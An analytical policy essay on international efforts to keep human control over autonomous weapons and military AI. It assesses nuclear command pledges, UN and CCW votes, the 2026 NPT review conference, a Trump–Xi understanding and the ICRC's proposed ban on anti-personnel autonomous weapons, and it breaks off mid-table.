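# Narrow military AI agreements: steps toward a general rule of human control, or substitutes for one

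## Narrow agreements, the general rule, and how to tell a step from a ceiling

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have had a few for decades. Defensive systems such as the American Phalanx and Patriot can fire at incoming missiles without human input, and the Israeli Harpy circles over an area until it detects a radar, then attacks it. Advances in artificial intelligence, especially computer vision, now let militaries build this ability into many more weapons and use it against many more targets, including people. Governments have discussed at the United Nations since 2014 whether to require that humans stay in control, but they have not agreed on such a rule. Some states have instead made or proposed narrower commitments to keep humans in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons or to ban autonomous weapons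 that target people. Diplomats, campaigners and scholars disagree about whether these commitments bring a general rule closer or take its place.

### What human control means, and why states dispute it

Many states and campaigners want a rule that requires "meaningful human control", a phrase that the campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate, but they disagree on what it demands. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, concludes that no one standard fits all weapons. A navy frigate's defence system fires only at incoming anti-ship missiles, runs in autonomous mode for short periods and operates over open sea. Sauer, a political scientist who also belongs to a group that co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, counts that system as under human control, even though the machine selects and engages each missile. For an AI-assisted gun on a tank in a city, a human with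 a good grasp of the situation would have to trigger every shell.

This makes the subject awkward for arms control. Older treaties defined a piece of hardware, counted it and capped the number. Nobody can tell by looking at a weapon how much it depends on human input, and almost any weapon can be given autonomous functions. A rule therefore has to set out which decisions humans must make, with what kind of weapon, in what surroundings and against what target, and each of these can be disputed separately.

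Some of the vagueness is convenient. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Chang (2025), in *Taming the Terminator*, notes that the Pentagon directive behind the phrase does not clearly define "appropriate". Militaries also have a motive to keep the limit vague. A weapon that needs no radio link is harder to jam and reacts faster, so the advantage comes from leaving the human out. Governments could give up blinding lasers without losing much, as Sauer points out, whereas they expect autonomy to change how wars are fought. A few states also doubt that the world needs a new rule. Russia holds that the existing law of war already covers these weapons, while most governments at the latest talks replied that the law's drafters never had automated targeting in mind, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous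 weapons* (2026).

### Two narrow agreements and the general rule

A general rule would require human control over the use of force by all weapons with autonomous functions, whatever the target. A narrow agreement is a shared commitment, binding or not, that covers only one weapon, use or kind of target.

One kind of narrow agreement builds on the nuclear pledge, a state's commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. It concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and a leader gives up very little by promising not to let a machine make the launch decision. The promise also does not cover conventional weapons such as a drone that hunts infantry.

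The other is an anti-personnel ban, which would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. This comes much closer to the worry that started the debate, which Sauer recalls was about machines that kill humans, not machines that shoot down mortar shells. The ban would still let a weapon choose vehicles, radars or buildings as targets for itself, including ones with people inside. Many of its supporters want it as half of a two-tier approach, a treaty design that prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the others. It becomes a narrow agreement only if states adopt the ban without the restrictions.

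### Where states make the rules

The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties. The treaty itself restricts little. Its rules are in separate protocols, each covering one category of weapon. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, counts five so far, and the newest dates from 2003. The parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal that every other country supports. Human Rights Watch, in *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting this. But the consensus rule is also much of the reason those four states take part.

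A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems does this work within the CCW. In 2023 the parties told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's Dutch chair prepared a draft, which delegates revised from session to session, and Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) lists the growing number of governments ready to negotiate on that basis. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed 25 days of treaty negotiations in 2027. The CCW's Review Conference did not accept this proposal. On 21 November 2026 it gave the GGE two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and postponed deciding whether the result will be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, spoke of a "glass half full or half empty" in Associated Press' *Nations at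 UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

The First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament, decides by majority vote, so it can adopt a text without the support of the states whose weapons the text covers. Its resolutions do not bind governments, though they can commission reports and convene talks. In 2023 a first resolution on autonomous weapons, which requested a report on states' views, passed by 164 votes to 5, according to the United Nations record. A year later the Committee set up talks in New York that included all states for the first time (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*). The 2025 text, which 156 states supported, called on the CCW to finish the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).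 In October 2026, 163 states voted to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations", according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The demands thus grew while the majority stayed about the same size. The United States was not among the five opponents in 2023, but in 2026 it voted against, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. A separate resolution on human control of nuclear weapon systems passed by 115 votes to 8, with the United States and other nuclear-armed nations among the eight, according to TRANSCEND's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

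Governments also make voluntary commitments outside both bodies. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), first in The Hague in 2023 and then in Seoul in 2024. Each produced a document that governments could choose to endorse. The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. A state that dislikes such a text can decline to sign it but cannot block it. In a 2023 paper for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, the arms control specialist Simon Cleobury considers declarations quick to make and useful for setting norms. But they have no accountability mechanism, and Cleobury warns that a state can revoke a unilateral promise at any time.

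### The case for small steps and the case against

Incrementalists start from what rivals will accept. Chang thinks competition between the United States, China and Russia makes a comprehensive treaty on military AI unlikely in the short term, and so proposes starting with the most dangerous uses, such as autonomous control of nuclear weapons, and with modest measures like crisis hotlines. Chang hopes these will "lay the groundwork" for broader rules. Officials who have struck one deal know their counterparts, can reuse its wording, and have some evidence of whether the other side keeps its promises. Chang's model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for American and Soviet ships and aircraft operating near each other.

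Cleobury goes further and includes a step toward the general rule in the narrow agreement itself. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each promise never to use AI in their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). A Council resolution would endorse these promises and call on all states to declare that humans will decide on any use of force. Cleobury admits that such a call is weaker than a treaty obligation and that agreement in the Council is "a big if", but regards the result as a building block for later negotiations.

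The United States also seems to believe that modest texts lead to broader ones, and to oppose them for that reason. In 2025 it voted against a First Committee resolution on military AI that mainly set up an exchange of views, after voting for a similar one the year before. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American explanation that the resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. If opponents of a general rule see every narrow agreement this way, narrow agreements will not be the easy first step they are supposed to be.

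Critics of incrementalism worry first that diplomats have limited time and patience. In October 2026, the Peruvian chair of the CCW's relevant committee floated a compromise that allowed for fifteen negotiating days a year. Sauer describes diplomats in Geneva who, after campaigns on landmines, cluster munitions, the arms trade and nuclear weapons, seemed "outright annoyed" at the push for yet another prohibition treaty. If governments are willing to make only one more agreement, it matters a good deal which one they get.

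Their other worry is that a small result lets states call the problem solved. In 2019 the CCW parties adopted eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons, none of them legally binding. Germany's foreign ministry called their adoption an important milestone and described the principles as a "politically binding regulation". Campaigners tended to regard such principles as redundant. Their coalition, Stop Killer Robots, similarly said before the 2026 Review Conference that states should reject any mandate aimed at less than a protocol as "a meaningless waste of resources".

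Most of these complaints are about weak texts and endless talks rather than narrow scope. A binding ban on anti-personnel systems would be narrow but would avoid much of the criticism, and Stop Killer Robots itself objected to the November decision partly because it delays prohibitions on such systems. Nearly all of the criticism applies to a nuclear pledge in a summit declaration. The two camps therefore disagree more about some narrow agreements than about others.

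Supporters and critics of narrow agreements differ most in their guesses about what could be achieved instead. If the United States and Russia would refuse a general rule under any circumstances, and a rule without them would be worth little, then a nuclear pledge doesn't displace anything valuable and even a small gain is welcome. But if a determined majority could write a general rule on its own and draw the others in later, then years spent on a narrower agreement are a loss.

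### The missing comparison

A narrow agreement is a stepping stone if it makes a broader agreement more likely or brings it about sooner, and a ceiling if it makes a broader agreement less likely or delays it. Both definitions depend on what would have happened without the narrow agreement, so the order of events alone cannot show which it was.

Whether a general rule follows a narrow agreement does not show whether that agreement was a step or a ceiling. Suppose states conclude an anti-personnel ban in 2029 and a general human control rule in 2040. If they would have concluded the general rule in 2034 with no ban to settle for, the ban delayed the rule by six years and was a ceiling. Now suppose 2040 arrives without a general rule. The ban was still a step if it raised the chance of a general rule by that year from 5 per cent to 20 per cent, since failure remained the likelier outcome. A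 comprehensive nuclear test ban followed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty by 33 years, and the gap alone does not show whether the partial treaty helped or delayed it. Chang's examples show that rivals managed modest agreements in bad times, but they leave the same question open because Chang does not compare them with a similar rivalry in which nobody made the modest agreement first.

Collecting more cases is of limited help, because other causes can make narrow deals look like either substitutes or steps. Governments tend to settle for a narrow deal when something blocks the broad one, so narrow deals and missing general rules will often occur together even where the first did nothing to cause the second. When relations thaw, however, governments may sign small and large agreements in quick succession, and the small ones seem to have led to the large ones when the thaw led to both.

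That leaves the traces that an agreement would leave behind if it really pushed events one way or the other:

- Negotiators of the broader text copy definitions or clauses from the narrow one and so avoid reopening an old fight.
- The narrow agreement has already paid for something the broader one needs, such as contact points between militaries, inspection methods or training rules, which lowers the cost of going on.
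- Campaign funding, press coverage or ministers' attention drops after the narrow deal, and drops faster than it does on similar issues where no deal was struck.
- Delegates cite the narrow deal as a reason why wider rules are unnecessary.

None of these is proof, and the first can be evidence of either a step or a ceiling. The seven states that proposed negotiations in October 2026 built on the GGE's "set of elements", so the wording of the 2023 mandate did carry forward. But that mandate also avoided settling the instrument's legal form, with the phrase "without prejudging its nature", and the November 2026 decision left the form open again.

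The last trace also needs care, because a government that has made up its mind can easily swap one argument for another. Russia already argues that the general law of war makes a new rule unnecessary, so little would have changed if it one day cited a nuclear pledge instead. The argument would mean more coming from a government that used to support the general rule.

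## Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons, and whether they have widened

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said, in one form or another, that humans should stay in control of nuclear weapons. Three of them did so jointly in 2022, so there are now four years of evidence on what follows a narrow pledge. Governments could have widened it by bringing in more states, covering more of the process that leads to a launch, or including conventional weapons. Only including conventional weapons would be a step towards a general rule of human control, but governments are unlikely to take that step if they cannot widen the pledge even for nuclear weapons.

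### What governments have promised

In 2021, before any government had raised the idea internationally, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects this wording and later ones.

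In June 2022 Britain promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI it used in its strategic systems. In August it made a longer pledge with the United States and France, two of the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In a joint working paper for an NPT conference, the three promised human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. In October the Biden administration adapted this wording for its Nuclear Posture Review, the main statement of American nuclear policy. The new version referred to a human "in the loop" and covered decisions to stop using nuclear weapons as well as decisions to start.

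The Blueprint for Action from the REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024 repeated the 2022 formula nearly word for word. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint. On 16 November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a shorter formula, the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Congress wrote its own version into section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025, stating that AI should not weaken the rule that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires "positive human actions".

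Four more statements followed in 2026. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". The other three came in national reports for that spring's NPT review conference. The Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the President's decisions. Russia wrote that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by its highest leaders. France referred to the 2022 paper.

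None of this binds one state to another. Section 1638 is a law, but it sets out American policy, which Congress can change.

### What each promise covers in a launch

A leader has the least time when deciding whether to fire back before incoming missiles land. A satellite detects the heat of a rocket engine, and software has to distinguish a missile from a harmless source such as sunlight on clouds. Officers compare the alert with radar data and judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading. Planners prepare response options, each with its own targets and weapons. The leader picks one or decides to wait. If the leader orders a strike, the command system encodes the order and sends it to crews in silos, submarines and aircraft, who check that it is genuine and carry it out.

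AI could help at most of these steps, and the largest nuclear powers are interested. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, reproduces researcher Alice Saltini's comparison of American, Chinese and Russian sources. Sources from all three countries discuss using AI for early warning and targeting. American sources also call for decision-support tools for planning, Chinese ones describe command decisions as a major field for AI, and Russian ones mention using it to help plan retaliation.

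The table shows where each wording, read literally, requires human control. "Assumed" means the text refers to a sovereign or presidential decision and presupposes that a person makes it.

| Commitment | Warning and assessment | Options | Decision | Transmission and launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, 2022 (France cited it again in 2026) | Critical actions only | Critical actions only | Assumed | Critical actions only |
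| REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | Critical actions only | Critical actions only | Assumed | Critical actions only |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Section 1638, US defence act for 2025 | No | No | Assumed | Yes |
| India, February 2026 | No | No | Yes | No |
| United States, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Assumed | Yes |
| Russia, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |

The wording that Biden and Xi agreed on covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before that decision, software may have filtered the sensor data, estimated the size of the attack and ranked the responses. A president who has a few minutes to act, and a display that reports incoming missiles with high confidence, may have full control of the decision and still start a nuclear war over a false alarm.

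In a January 2026 paper for RSIS, Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani explain why such errors are plausible. Developers have little data for training and testing nuclear command software. An adversary could tamper with that data so that the system ignores certain threats, and the tampering might go unnoticed until a crisis. Operators under pressure may also trust a machine's output because it looks more objective than a colleague's opinion. These problems all arise before the leader makes a decision.

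The 2022 formula covers the earlier steps because it includes the word "informing". The word "critical" weakens it, since each government decides for itself which actions are critical and need not tell anyone. "Involvement" is also easy to satisfy, because an officer who clicks to confirm the software's output is involved.

The Pentagon's 2012 definition of "in the loop" applies to weapons and requires a human operator to select specific targets and authorise the attack on them. Early-warning systems don't attack targets, so the definition doesn't cover what a human in the loop of such a system should do. According to the Arms Control Association, the nuclear powers have no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and the major ones are not holding talks on how to put human control into practice, although others have proposed such talks.

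No government has promised to keep AI out of any of these steps. One defensible reason is that better analysis of sensor data could reduce false alarms, as ORF points out. A state can therefore keep every one of these pledges while automating much of what its leader sees.

### More states, but no more of the launch process

The earlier pledges helped bring in one other state, Pakistan. In a submission to the UN, it noted that "some states have publicly committed" to meaningful human control over nuclear use, supported the principle and urged all nuclear powers to endorse it. Israel and North Korea are the only nuclear-armed states missing from the Arms Control Association's list.

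Most newcomers chose shorter wordings, though. China accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. India accepted similar wording, but its plural "decisions" might also cover steps such as raising the alert level. Russia did not specify any step. Only Pakistan accepted the full 2022 formula, by endorsing the Blueprint. Biden's officials may have wanted Xi to accept the longer formula too, but he did not.

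The original three have kept their wording, so the newcomers' shorter versions have not replaced it. The closest to an advance is the American phrase "in all cases", but the same sentence omits "all actions critical to". Read strictly, that sentence requires only one human somewhere in the flow of information, whereas the 2022 text required one at every critical action. Officials may only have been shortening a long sentence, but without agreed definitions, outsiders cannot tell.

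The pledge has at least lasted. Days after Biden met Xi, the Center for AI Policy warned in *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024) that Donald Trump might hold back from an agreement, perhaps to use it in bargaining. Eighteen months later, the Trump administration repeated the American policy in its NPT report. Because the pledge requires so little, a new government has little reason to drop it, so its survival is weak evidence about how a more demanding pledge would fare.

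### The General Assembly tries to widen the pledge

States without nuclear weapons made the most ambitious attempt to build on these texts. Mexico proposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command to the First Committee in October 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The UN's record of the draft lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as co-sponsors. All six states belong to the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

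The UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025. The preamble quotes both the Biden–Xi wording and the formula about informing and executing decisions, which it credits to France and Britain. The resolution goes well beyond both by calling for human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, covering every step from the satellite to the launch crew. It also drops the qualifier "critical".

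In the resolution, the Assembly also urged the nuclear powers to publish policies that implement human control and rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It invited them to tell other states how they do this, as far as national security allows. It called for common understandings and confidence-building measures in disarmament forums, and put the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session. A government that intended its pledge to lead to further commitments could have treated most of these requests as a way to continue.

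The sponsors seem to have foreseen the risk that human control would become the most that states would agree to. The preamble affirms that measures to reduce nuclear risk "are not a substitute for nuclear disarmament", and the demands apply "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". States that voted for human control therefore also endorsed disarmament as the larger aim. That probably made the text more attractive to its supporters and less attractive to the states it addressed.

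The Assembly passed it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained. So none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour, including those whose own pledges the preamble quotes.

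On the same day, a resolution supporting the nuclear ban treaty passed by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions. Mexico's resolution received almost the same number of votes in favour, which suggests that the usual supporters of nuclear disarmament carried it too. But it drew far fewer votes against and far more abstentions. The totals don't show which states voted differently on the two resolutions, but it looks as if many governments that reject the ban treaty were reluctant to vote against human control of nuclear weapons.

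### Why the nuclear powers refused

France, the United Kingdom and the United States said in a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered by France, that they could not support the resolution because it did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They then repeated their 2022 pledge of human control over nuclear weapons, calling it a "long-standing commitment".

The resolution does mention some benefits of AI, despite the three governments' complaint. It says that AI could improve the verification of nuclear disarmament and that states should explore this fully. The governments presumably wanted it to acknowledge benefits in nuclear operations. Their own formula lets them use AI there as long as humans control whatever the governments consider critical. The resolution would have put the whole system under human control and oversight, and asked the governments to publish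 how they would ensure this.

Other nuclear powers gave different reasons, which RSIS summarises. Russia considered it premature for the General Assembly to discuss the subject before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. China abstained, although its reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan complained that the text left out risks from AI beyond command systems. It also thought the sponsors had overlooked how much nuclear powers differ in how they run these systems and what they disclose about them.

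Mennesson and Harjani call the resolution a "first stepping stone" towards practical rules, and the pledges supplied some of its wording. It is less clear how much they helped, because the sponsors had opposed nuclear weapons for years and could have written a demand for human control without Biden or Xi. They could quote the pledges to argue that the nuclear powers had already conceded the principle. This may have made other states uncomfortable about voting no, but no nuclear power voted for the resolution.

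A more sceptical reading is that the Western governments treat the 2022 formula as the most they will accept, and cite it whenever they are asked for more. The explanation of vote fits this reading well, because it gives the refusal first and the pledge straight after. ORF likewise attributes the major nuclear powers' opposition to a wish to avoid commitments that could constrain them later.

However, the rest of the French speech suggests that the pledge made little difference to the three governments' vote on Mexico's text. In the same speech, they rejected several other nuclear resolutions, including texts on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear war, although they had no comparable pledge to offer in their place. They also denied that the ban treaty contributes "in any way" to customary international law, the unwritten rules that can bind states without a treaty. They would very likely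 have voted against Mexico's text even without the 2022 paper, and given only the reason about benefits.

It seems more likely that they object to any outside say over their nuclear forces. Russia has come close to saying so. British and French votes also support this reading. On the day the two countries opposed resolution 80/23, neither voted against or abstained on a resolution that looked ahead to negotiations on autonomous weapons. Their refusal on nuclear command is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a general rule of human control. The United States and Russia voted against both texts, so a dislike of outsiders discussing nuclear weapons cannot be their only motive. The United States also opposes global governance of AI more broadly.

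Even so, the resolution may have prompted some new national statements. India made its statement two months after the Assembly asked for explicit declarations, and three of the five NPT powers addressed human control in their reports that spring. But the American and French reports restated policies from 2022. India had already stressed human judgement in military AI in a submission to the First Committee in October 2025, and the resolution's request was addressed to "nuclear-weapon States", which under the NPT do not include India. The request might have affected the timing of these statements, but they did not go into detail.

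### The 2026 review conference drops the language

If the General Assembly was the wrong forum, the NPT review conference of April and May 2026 should have been a better one. All five recognised nuclear powers belong to the treaty, and the conference decides by consensus, so nobody can outvote them. The three Western governments chose the previous review conference for their 2022 paper.

The first draft of the final document referred to human control over nuclear weapons. By the fourth revision, according to the UN's *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, that reference was gone, as was a passage on reducing the risks from new technologies, including interference with command and control. The draft now contained more on dialogue, crisis communications and discussions of the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies. This was much closer to what the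 three Western powers had asked for in the First Committee.

Accounts of who was responsible differ somewhat. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes in *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026) that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command. If so, the United States, Britain and France were willing to accept a shared text on human control in May, after voting against one in December, and their earlier objection was mainly to the Assembly or to Mexico's wording. But *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes all five nuclear powers working together to remove specific commitments from the draft, though it doesn't single out AI. Russia may have objected openly to language that the others did not mind losing.

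Oddly, Russia described human judgement as decisive in nuclear matters in its own report to the same conference and then, on Rauf's account, kept human control out of the common document. This is presumably because a government that writes its own pledge can choose the words and decide what they mean.

The conference failed chiefly because Iran and the United States could not agree on a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme, not because the human control language had been deleted. The final document never came up for adoption. The American delegation said it had been prepared to accept the fourth revision, which no longer contained the human control language.

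The episode shows that the language on human control had little political weight. When the United States tried to remove support for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from the draft, a large majority of states kept it in, as Flatoff and Kimball report. Human control had received 118 votes in the General Assembly six months earlier, but nobody managed to keep it in the draft. For most of these states it was one item on a long list, and they cared more about defending other disarmament commitments.

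On 4 December 2026, at the end of a conference at UN headquarters, the parties to the nuclear ban treaty called for nuclear weapons to stay under human control in view of the risks from AI. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* puts their number at 75 and notes that the nuclear powers did not attend. The states most willing to write a stronger rule on nuclear command therefore have no nuclear weapons themselves.

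### Conventional weapons and the Shenzhen understanding

In 2024, the Center for AI Policy expected an agreement on nuclear weapons to be far easier to reach than one on other autonomous weapons, because most militaries will want the faster reactions those other weapons offer. Its fallback for them was shared norms on testing before deployment, a much more modest aim than human control over each attack.

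Similar wording about nuclear and autonomous weapons is weak evidence that the nuclear pledge has spread, because some of the terms were applied to autonomous weapons first. The Pentagon defined a human "in the loop" for weapons systems a decade before the Nuclear Posture Review used the phrase for presidential decisions. Pakistan's phrase "meaningful human control" over nuclear use also comes from the debate on autonomous weapons.

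China and Russia have both endorsed human control over weapons in general, at least in principle. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 calls for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, but China abstained on the General Assembly's autonomous weapons resolution soon afterwards. In a December 2024 comment to the UN, Russia described human control over weapons with AI as an important constraint but opposed the use of "meaningful human control" and similar terms in international agreements, arguing that they have no clear definition in international law. Both governments can support the principle while deciding for themselves what it requires.

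The best candidate for a real extension of these pledges is an understanding between Trump and Xi in November 2026. At a White House summit in September, Xi urged that AI stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). They agreed there to set up a channel on AI safety, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In the interview, covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also described the agreement more broadly, as human involvement in "any military decisions" that use AI.

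This would reach well beyond the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But "involved" is a weaker requirement than "control", and "major" could exclude most uses of force. If a commander orders an offensive with a thousand autonomous drones, a human has launched the operation, but the drones can then pick out and kill soldiers with no further human decision. The dispute over autonomous weapons is about those later choices. On the narrower of Bessent's two versions, the understanding adds conventional operations to the nuclear pledge, but it would still have the two governments give up only wars that a machine starts by itself, which neither is likely to want.

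It is also uncertain whether Beijing understands the agreement in the same way. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, a report of the meeting by China's state news agency Xinhua, Yang and Wang (2026) write that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. They mention neither an agreement on military decisions nor nuclear weapons. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the two leaders as holding very different positions on the day they met. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

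Even if both leaders meant what Bessent described, the 2024 pledge may not have led to it. The pledge gave them a precedent on the same subject between the same two countries, but AI had advanced a great deal since then, and that alone could have put military use on the agenda. A text that cites the nuclear statement or reuses its terms would be evidence of a link, but the two governments have not published one.

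Washington and Beijing have agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, and their leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. So far, the extension to conventional weapons is based on a television interview with a finance minister. Neither government has yet set down what counts as a major operation or what the human has to do in it.

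## A ban on autonomous weapons that target people

The nuclear pledges do not prohibit weapons that select which soldiers to kill. An anti-personnel ban would prohibit all such weapons, whatever a commander had approved beforehand. The proposal has prominent backers, but hardly any want the ban on its own.

### Where the proposal comes from

The best-known version comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that watches over the Geneva Conventions and advises governments on the law of war. In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest. The ICRC (2026) maintains this position. It counts a system as unpredictable if nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain how it works and what it will do. The restrictions on other systems would limit their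 targets and the duration, area and scale of their use. The ICRC's models include the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration on exploding bullets and the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, both of which governments adopted to prevent suffering rather than respond to it.

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that we must not cross" and asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026. The GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said this March that governments would realistically miss the deadline, ThePrint reported. The moral line became a slogan for the ban and is still invoked, though its meaning has drifted. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the GGE's last session, Panama's delegate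 attributes a "dangerous moral red line" to Guterres and the ICRC but applies it to weapons that operate without human control. Prohibiting those weapons would be a general human control rule, not a ban on targeting people.

Campaigners also combine the two ideas. Stop Killer Robots' *Box I* (2025), a statement to the GGE, calls for both prohibitions and duties of human control, covering a wide range of systems. *Targeting people* (2019), by Article 36, the group that coined "meaningful human control", argues for the prohibition but stresses that it would not be sufficient.

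A few analysts have considered the ban as a measure on its own. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, discussed it in his 2018 book *Army of None* as one of several alternatives to a ban on all fully autonomous weapons. As an alternative, it is a measure governments might still accept after refusing a broader ban.

### How a weapon recognises its target

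Any weapon that finds its own targets needs a description of them. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) calls this description a target profile and defines it as the set of conditions under which the system will apply force. A landmine has about the simplest profile, a certain weight on a pressure plate. The Harpy's profile is a certain kind of radar signal.

A newer drone may carry a camera and software trained on many thousands of images. In each frame, the software locates objects, estimates how closely each one resembles the classes it has learned, and selects any that score above a set threshold. The drone then checks other conditions, such as whether the object is inside the permitted area, and attacks if all of them are met. Its operators know what kind of object will trigger an attack, but not which particular one, or exactly when and where.

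An anti-personnel ban would restrict the target profiles that autonomous weapons may use. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that a future treaty prohibit the development and use of systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that "otherwise represents" people. The first half of this wording closely follows the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine, which excludes mines designed for vehicles.

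The second half of the ICRC's sentence closes a loophole. Without it, a programmer could write a profile for a rifle, a helmet or a phone signal and claim that the weapon attacks only objects. But a rifle moving across a field nearly always has somebody carrying it, so its profile in effect represents a person. Vehicles are a harder case because they too have people inside, yet the sentence would not cover a vehicle's profile.

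### One pickup under three rules

Suppose a commander expects enemy trucks on a rural road and sends a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. For the next hour, the munition may attack anything in a ten-square-kilometre area that has a warm engine, the outline of a vehicle and a speed above walking pace. A driver enters the area in a pickup with four passengers in the back. The software classifies the pickup as a vehicle, the pickup meets the other conditions, and the munition attacks.

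An anti-personnel ban would not have prevented this. The profile describes a vehicle, so the ban would not apply, whether the passengers are soldiers or farm workers. If they jump out and run, the ban would forbid the munition from chasing them but would still allow it to hit the pickup while they are standing next to it. The ban would apply if the software counted warm bodies in the back as a sign of a troop carrier, because the presence of people would then help trigger the attack. Programmers could instead use the same ability to detect people to make the munition hold its fire.

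The existing law of war protects the passengers to some extent, since attackers must do what is feasible to verify that a target is military. According to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, an attacker can meet this duty before deploying the weapon if an operator has already selected the target. In the example, the commander has checked only a category of vehicle and a stretch of road, so nobody has verified that this pickup is a military target.

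A two-tier treaty on the ICRC's model would stop the attack through its restrictions rather than its prohibitions. The ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. A pickup becomes a military objective only through its use, for instance when it carries fighters, and may stop being one when they get out. The ICRC gives the similar example of a civilian bus that carried troops but returned to ordinary service before the strike.

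Under a general rule of human control, the outcome depends on how the rule defines control. If a human has to approve each target, someone must look at the pickup before the munition attacks it. The ICRC gave a less strict reading of existing law in the GGE, under which humans must control the effects of a weapon in the circumstances of a specific attack but need not directly control the weapon. A commander might meet that standard by limiting the weapon to a short flight over an area known to be empty of civilians. A target profile that includes every moving vehicle would be very hard to defend on a public road.

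The table compares what each rule would add to existing law, with the ICRC's proposals standing for the two-tier treaty.

| What the weapon selects by itself | Anti-personnel ban alone | Two-tier treaty | General human control rule |
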